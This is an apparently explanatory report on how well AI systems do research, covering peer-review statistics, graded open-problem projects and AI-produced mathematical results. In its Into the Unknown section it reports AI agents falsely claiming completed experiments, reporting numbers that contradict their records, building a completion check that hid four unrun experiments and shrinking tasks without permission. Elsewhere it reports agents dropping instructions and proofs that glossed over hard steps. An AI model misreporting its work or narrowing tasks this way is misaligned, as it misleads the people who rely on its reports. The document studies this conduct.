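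Other systems have had more success. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, though people had helped with them to varying degrees. The company Intology announced in 2025 that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, which is far more selective than a workshop. These results show that an AI system can write a paper that passes review, but because the developers chose which papers to submit, we can't compare the systems' success rate with that of researchers.

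Even a fair acceptance rate would be a rough measure, because the decision depends heavily on who reviews the paper. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. Because both committees rejected most papers, they would have disagreed on only 35% (2 × 0.23 × 0.77) even if each had accepted 23% at random. Half of the actual disagreements, or about 12.5% of all the papers, were papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. The second committee therefore rejected more than half of the 23% that the first accepted.

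### How many papers a comparison needs

Averaging over many papers can overcome this kind of disagreement, and we can calculate how many are needed. Suppose the true quality of papers varies with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and each review adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, is then 50% for a single review. This figure is realistic, since Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

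With k reviews per paper, the variance of a paper's average score is 1 + 1/k. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between AI and human papers at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many papers on each side:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/k) / d²

Take d as 0.3, which would put the average AI paper ahead of about 62% of human papers. The table gives the numbers needed.

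| Reviews per paper | Papers on each side | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | 698 |
| 3 | 233 | 1,398 |
| 10 | 192 | 3,840 |
| Unlimited | 175 | – |

Adding more reviews per paper soon stops helping, because papers differ in quality however accurately reviewers rate them. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nine times as many papers, or about 2,100 in each group with three reviews per paper.

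The comparison of research proposals in 2024 had 49 ideas on each side and about two reviews per idea. Under the same assumptions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more. A true difference of 0.3 would have been missed 77% of the time, and the two sides would then have counted as equal by the definition of parity that Microsoft's researchers used. A better way to test parity is to set a margin in advance, such as 0.3, and check whether the data rule out any larger difference in either direction. With three reviews per paper, that takes about 254 papers on each side, even if the two groups are exactly equal.

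Experts can agree much less in small studies. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked two experts to rate 21 AI-written analyses of lung cancer data on a 7-point scale, without knowing which ones came from agents with extra medical research tools. Analyses from those agents scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by an average of 0.67 points. The estimated reliability of the ratings was slightly below zero, which can happen in small samples and means that they showed no detectable agreement about quality.

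Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. Si's team paid $50 a review in 2025, and at that rate the 1,398 reviews in the table would cost about $70,000. The agents' own journal produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65.

### An error that all the reviewers share

The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so that one reviewer's harshness cancels another's generosity. Suppose instead that all reviewers misjudge AI papers by b_A and human papers by b_H. If the true average qualities are q_A and q_H, the measured lead is

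D = (q_A − q_H) + (b_A − b_H) + noise

More papers and reviews reduce the noise but leave b_A − b_H unchanged. Suppose the AI's papers are better by 0.3, but reviewers undervalue them by 0.5 because the arguments are hard for them to follow. The human papers would then lead by 0.2 on average. With 233 papers on each side, that lead would be close to statistically significant. With 23,300, it would be about 19 times its standard error, and the study would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

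An error that reviewers share can also favour AI. In the ideas experiment, scores for the AI proposals fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than scores for the human ones after people carried out the proposals. Hiring ten times as many reviewers in 2024 would only have made the AI's apparent lead more certain. Removing the error took about 100 hours of work on each idea.

When 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses, the less a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the more novel it seemed, but also the less feasible and less likely to be true. How likely an idea seemed to be true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty in whether a scientist would adopt it. Many of the unfamiliar hypotheses were probably wrong, so this caution may be reasonable. But every specialist might react the same way to a correct hypothesis that the whole field had overlooked. Hiding its author would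 make no difference, because they would be reacting to the idea itself. Experts who know the problem best may have the strongest preference for their own approach. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges this risk when a paper's own authors grade an AI's attempt at the same question.

Replacing opinions with checks would help where possible. In the agents' journal, AI referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor learned more by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and running them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion.

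Researchers could also try to measure the bias and subtract it, by mixing in older papers whose value has since become clear. This would not show how reviewers treat work that nobody in the field can yet follow, because experts now understand the older papers. Reviewers might reject such work because it makes no sense to them, or accept it because it looks impressive and they can't find a mistake, so even the direction of the bias is unknown.

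## Open research problems graded by the scientists who know them best

Problems set by specialists who have worked on them for weeks or months test AI more demandingly than conference review, in which a reviewer usually spends a few hours on a paper about a question somebody else chose. The specialist supplies a problem whose answer is unpublished or unknown, an AI agent works on it for hours or days, and the specialist then grades the result or sets the conditions for grading it. The agent can't look up the answer, and a grader who has already tried the obvious approaches is not easily impressed by them.

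Three projects used this design in 2026, and they left different amounts of the research to the AI. First Proof asked for proofs of mathematical statements. The shadow evaluations asked for a whole paper on a question the specialists had just answered in a paper of their own. Into the Unknown asked for a paper on a question nobody had answered.

### Theorems whose proofs were still private

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical research. They had answered each with a proof of about five pages or less and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, or steps towards a larger result, and many would not have been worth publishing alone.

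Anyone could try the questions in the meantime. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that all the AI attempts together solved at least six. But the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check, and they could not always tell how much humans had contributed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems and had not run a properly controlled evaluation.

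The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four AI systems each received ten new problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written which. At least two of them read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to correct it without further checking. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed.

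In the third round, in October, wrong answers lost marks, so a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil is an academic team's software for combining several models, including GPT-6 Astra.

| Round | Longest human proof | Public model used directly | ProofCouncil |
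|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | 2 of 10 | – |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $3,200 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 7 of 10, for $36 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

The problems differed each time, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the scores rose even as the organisers allowed longer proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports much lower October scores for other systems. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean solved four, although First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of the two models MerLean runs on. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none.

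As with FrontierMath, people had already solved every problem, so even a perfect score could put a system ahead of individual mathematicians but not ahead of all mathematicians combined.

The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Jonathan Mattingly and two colleagues needed four to five weeks for a problem about an equation with random noise, and one AI system solved it with a different method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth estimated that a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes had taken the equivalent of three to four full days, but no system made substantial progress on it.

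A correct proof can also be less original than a reader would infer from its score. Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years, set a similar problem about Möbius strips. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof would solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three AI systems solved the problem, all by adapting the published proof. Several solutions copied the proof's terminology and labels without citing it, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism if a person did it. On three other problems, however, AI systems found arguments that differed from the human ones.

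Referees noticed that the systems tended to write out the routine steps in detail but say little about the hardest one, sometimes calling it "standard" without proving it. This makes a flawed proof slow to grade, because the error is in the step with the least detail. Citations have since improved, but in October the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

First Proof covers only the last stage of mathematical research, when somebody has already found the question and the concepts needed to state it. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the earlier stages at least as important but say they have no concrete proposal for testing them.

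### Six days on someone else's research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The scientists who wrote the unpublished paper then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent must decide which hypotheses to test and what evidence would settle them, so it does more of the research than an agent that only has to raise a score.

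The researchers used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about a warning system for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The system had to raise an alarm when TabPFN became less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers.

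Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors for experiments and the open web, and could send its drafts to AI reviewers. The authors of the two papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. They rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
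| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to step in only for a bug in OpenClaw and for matters such as passwords. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed the authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

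- **Poor judgement about what is publishable.** The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not redesign the experiments.
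- **Failure to backtrack.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a seventh.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it again.
- **Instruction drift.** The agents stopped following some instructions as the work went on. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

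The list is more reliable about what went wrong than about why. The researchers who ran the study disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or fixated on an early idea.

OpenClaw could have caused some of these failures, so the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. The new agent found data that had changed in the real world, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its main experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. It also misjudged its budget, this time by spending too quickly. It used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

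Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If agents succeeded on half of all such questions, they would still fail on both of two questions a quarter of the time. The evidence about the ways agents fail is stronger, because similar problems appeared in all five runs, including two early trials with weaker settings and the repeat with Codex.

The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have biased them. David Africa's review of the personality paper shows some sign of this. He said in a side comment that the paper missed the point of the human team's paper, but that this did not belong in a formal review. His formal criticisms were more specific, and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper made many of the same ones. For example, both objected that the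 agent had hand-picked the personality traits.

That agreement is only modestly reassuring, because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Kirgis and colleagues note that two bad papers aren't enough to tell whether a reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that other experts could judge for themselves.

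### Fifteen questions that nobody had answered

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents on more problems. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each follow-up needed only a computer, was unpublished as far as the scientist knew, and would in the scientist's opinion merit publication if done well. Some aimed to beat an existing method. About half were more exploratory, such as measuring how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

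The scientists had no answer to compare the papers with, so they set conditions that a successful paper had to meet. An AI model turned their descriptions into task instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft required faster results on a "vast majority" of five test problems. In the final version, the top grade required a large gain on at least four of the five. On each of those, the new method had to match the old methods' accuracy with at most half the measurements. The agents saw all the conditions in advance.

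The conditions fall into three groups:

- **Integrity:** the paper makes no fabricated or unverifiable claims. Every number in it must match the records of the experiments, for example.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records include everything the task required.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

If a group k contains n_k conditions and a paper meets m_k of them, the paper's score for that group is

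p_k = m_k / n_k

Under strict grading, a paper passes a group only if p_k is 1, and it is valid only if it passes all three. Lee and colleagues also report an easier grade that requires p_k to be at least 0.9. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met if at least three verdicts were positive.

Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work. None of the 135 papers was valid. The table shows how many of each model's 15 papers passed each group under strict grading, with the number for the easier grade in brackets.

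| Model | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Each of the other four | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

In all, 114 papers failed on integrity. The most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Lee and colleagues classify these papers as not honest, but some of the faults look more like carelessness. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two sizes but left one size out of the program that launched the experiments. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check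 reported 41 of 41 experiments complete even though four planned experiments had never run.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results to make a paper look better, and the agents often dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But a false claim is a serious problem whatever the motive, because a scientist who receives a paper reporting experiments that never took place may have to go through the code and records to discover this.

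Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 58, the agent accepted a weak check of its own work. In 34, it identified a requirement it had missed but wrote up the shortfall or accepted a poorer solution, much as the TabPFN agent had done. In 21, it made the task smaller without permission. More time would probably not have helped, because the hours spent on a problem were almost unrelated to how many conditions the agent met.

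### How severe the grading was

All-or-nothing grading can make a fairly good paper look like a total failure. If a rubric has 30 conditions and an agent meets each one independently with probability q, it meets them all with probability q³⁰. An agent that meets 84% of conditions, about GPT-6 Astra's average on the rubrics for completeness and sufficiency, would produce a perfect paper only 0.5% of the time. It would need to meet nearly 98% to have an even chance of producing one. Real failures tend to cluster, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how an agent can improve a great deal while its all-or-nothing score stays at zero.

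Some of the conditions also concern paperwork. The grader found problems with files or records in 128 papers, such as the lack of a plan dated before the tests. A paper can be good science without such a plan, although the agents had clear instructions to provide one. The results on sufficiency are more informative. The grader marked 83 papers as missing the scientific targets themselves, but not the other 52. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met at least 90% of the sufficiency conditions on four of the 15 problems.

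The easier grade has its own weakness, because it treats all conditions as equally important. If the purpose of a study is to find a faster method and the new method is slower, the study has failed even if it meets the other 90% of the conditions.

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems but wrote no valid paper in 15 attempts on Into the Unknown. Different standards for passing explain part of the gap, since a First Proof solution could pass with small errors and poor citations. The tasks also differed greatly, because a mathematician had already stated each First Proof problem precisely, whereas an agent in Into the Unknown often had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

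To check the AI grader, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists papers by three of the agents, without saying which agent wrote each paper. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, then counted how many the rubrics covered and how often the grader agreed with the scientist on those.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Covered, and the grader agreed |
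|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near your own paper's quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The grader caught all of the scientists' criticisms about the stated goal, 78% of those about major weaknesses, and only 48% of those about quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, though the grader had rated the same discussion as substantive. A future agent could meet every condition and still write a paper that the scientist considers poor. Lee and colleagues accept this and leave judgments of scientific merit to expert reviewers.

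The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can show that the grader detects faults that experts find, but it is weak evidence about whether the grader also fails work that experts would pass. GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the highest-scoring agent, but the scientists saw none of its papers in this check, so their criticisms could not show whether it favoured its own work.

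### No researcher took the same test

None of the three projects gave people the same task under the same limits as the AI. The mathematicians in First Proof chose their own problems and took as long as they needed. The researchers in the shadow evaluations had worked on their questions for months. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a person would have abandoned a failing approach sooner and used the remaining hours. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

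Six working days is about 48 hours. In the ideas experiment, papers based on human ideas scored below the middle of the scale even after about twice that much work. A paper written in six days by a researcher new to the topic might well have been rejected too. Even the two original papers had not yet been through peer review, which is unpredictable for good papers. The shadow evaluations therefore show that the agents fell short of a specialist team with months to work, but not that they did worse than an ordinary researcher would have done in a week.

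Kirgis and colleagues do answer a related objection, that the agents had too little time. Neither of the main agents used up its budget, each had only one question from the original paper to answer, and the reviewers objected mostly to the choice of experiments, not the number. This is good reason to think that more time would not have made the agents succeed, but it doesn't show how well people would do with less time.

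*Into the Unknown* has no human comparison either, so nobody knows how often a scientist's paper would pass its strict grading. Lee and colleagues could find out by asking researchers from the same fields to attempt some of the 15 problems. In a shadow evaluation, an outside researcher could work on the same question with the same budget, and the specialist could grade both papers without knowing which was the AI's. Blind grading would also address the objection that the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, unless the writing style gave it away.

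Newer models meet more of the conditions in Into the Unknown. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, met 65% of the integrity conditions and 60% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% and 80%, and GPT-6 Astra met 98% and 84%. Either newer model would probably write better papers in a shadow evaluation than the ones Africa and Nguyen rejected, but neither has yet met a scientist's full standard on any of the 15 problems.

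Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They left Fable 5 out of the first study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The next round of First Proof is due in the first half of January 2027. ProofCouncil has already solved nine of ten problems, so the organisers may need harder ones to keep telling the best systems apart.

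## New results produced by AI

People had already solved the problems in First Proof and FrontierMath before any AI saw them. A system that solves an open problem has done something that everyone who had worked on it failed to do. Their failed attempts also indicate how hard the problem is, so nobody has to rely on a test writer's guess.

The age of an open problem is only a rough measure of its difficulty. It is more informative to know who tried to solve it and what they tried. A problem can stay open for 80 years despite years of work by hundreds of people, or because most people who tried it gave up after an afternoon. Experts who believed a conjecture may have worked hard to prove it and hardly looked for a counterexample.

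### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a simple square grid about 2n, but a finer grid does better. On a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid fivefold turns all those distances into 1, giving about 6n pairs. By choosing distances with more such combinations, Erdős reached

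n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed δ can be 0.014. With that value, the new count exceeds the old formula only when 0.014 is greater than C/log log n. If C were 0.5, n would need more than a thousand trillion digits, so nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points and counting.

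The model replaced the whole-number grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Number theorists had known the main tools since the 1960s but had not expected them to matter for points in a plane. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter, somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

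Many experts had tried to solve the problem, and Noga Alon believed that every mathematician in the field had thought about it. Erdős had offered a prize of $300, later raised to $500, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). But most of the experts thought the conjecture was true, so they had looked less hard for a counterexample than the 80 years suggest. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted also told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof would have been mathematically richer because it would probably have needed new methods.

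People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI's staff gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and it solved this one. Others soon built on the result. Sawin improved it, and *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) cites it in disproving another well-known conjecture.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, because nearby points never land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that every such map is also reversible as a whole.

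On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point xy is −3/2, so the coordinates of its image are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, then −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Software can confirm the determinant. Within a day or so, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others checked it in Lean.

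Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that more than a thousand terms have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients. Trying maps at random would therefore almost certainly have failed.

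At first nobody could say why the map worked. Mathew said that people could check the result but that it would be nice to have a story (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). A geometric explanation came four days after the announcement. In Tao's version, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different roots can be split into such a pair in three ways, so the product alone doesn't determine which pair it came from. But a small change in the factors moves the roots only slightly, so knowing the linear factor's approximate root is enough to tell the pairs apart. The map is therefore locally reversible, even though it is three-to-one overall.

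Another mathematician extended the result the next day by publishing an infinite family of counterexamples. Gao worked out examples in higher dimensions with help from Claude Fable 5 (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026). Arno van den Essen, who had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, wrote *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

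### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. All 650 ideas from the first round of that work had failed. On 6 October, OpenAI published an AI-produced proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. It rules out zeros in a strip at the outer edge of the region where they could lie, but not closer to the line.

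Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later. By Alpöge's account, he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He wanted to adapt Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for a similar statement in a simpler setting, but that argument relies on a kind of calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a promising substitute in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where it might apply. Claude then worked out much of the rest, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered parts of the proof.

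He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, because a written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before, says what Riemann meant.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
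3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept every step.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files of the Lean proof and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. People can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true, though they can't yet follow why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on 13 unproved statements. Three days later, a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof appeared, less than 0.5% as long as the original.

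Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts had spent little time on it directly because they saw no way to approach it. Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

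The proof is good evidence of what an exceptional, well-prepared mathematician can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. The attempt reported in August fell short and Alpöge's succeeded, but the model may have improved in between, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to him.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed their conjecture in 2009 while studying when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Take a polynomial f of degree d in n yes/no variables, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if f varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable must matter:

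largest influence ≥ (Var(f) / d)^c

Here a variable's influence measures how much f changes when that variable flips, Var(f) is the variance of f over random inputs, and c is a constant.

The conjecture applies to quantum computing because when a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input variables. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, fix its value, and repeat until the remaining variables barely affect the answer. If the conjecture holds, then on most inputs this takes only moderately more reads than the quantum computer needs.

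The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof, and Aaronson wrote that human experts had read and understood it. Mathematicians could therefore start using its ideas immediately, while they still had to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof.

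### A broken signature scheme and a robot in a yeast laboratory

HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In July 2026, after experts had reviewed it for two years, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving 128 bits would cut the number of steps needed to break a key from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

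The attack on HAWK took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in model usage. The researcher guided the model, and Willison (2026) quotes a prompt telling it "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a mistake in the attack, withdrew the scheme the next day.

Two years of review is a fairer measure of difficulty than the age of a famous conjecture, because the reviewers' job was to find this kind of weakness. But they had many other candidates to examine, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK. To estimate how likely Claude is to break the next scheme, a designer would also need to know how many other schemes it had attacked without success.

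*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied what the genes of baker's yeast do and was the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through its own experiments. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

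In 2009, King's team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce certain enzymes, and that 12 with no earlier evidence passed at the 5% significance level. If all 20 had been false, only about one would have passed by chance. Still, any one of the 12 could be a false positive, and a difference in how yeast grows can have more than one cause, so the team repeated some of the work by hand. Unlike a theorem, which a proof checker settles once, a laboratory result earns confidence as other people repeat it with different methods, which can take months.

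Adam was an early system built for one narrow task, and its hypotheses did not address questions that generations of biologists had failed to answer. But its record includes its failures, unlike the records of most of the more famous AI results.

### Five solutions out of how many?

Suppose one developer's AI system solves five of the eight open problems on a list published beforehand. Another developer announces solutions to five equally difficult problems but doesn't say how many its system tried. The table shows what each record would imply for three possible success rates.

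| True hit rate | Chance of solving at least five of eight | Attempts that yield five solutions on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 180 million | 500 |
| 10% | About 1 in 2,300 | 50 |
| 50% | About 1 in 3 | 10 |

The first record practically rules out a hit rate of 1% and makes 10% very unlikely. The second is consistent with all three rates. A fixed list helps only if the developer can't drop problems after seeing the results. Even then, eight problems leave a wide 95% interval for the hit rate, from about 24% to 91%.

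Even the number of solutions can mislead. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports that the model had found ten existing papers containing the answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, whether or not experts had tried and failed to solve it.

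Later announcements contained real proofs but often left out failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

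The release of 6 October is more informative. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and published 722 papers, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Counting each family as one solution, the model solved about 9% of the problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of three hours of computing each. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per solution.

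A 9% success rate is remarkable for problems like these. The problems included the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes Aaronson as saying that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. By one ranking, the release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

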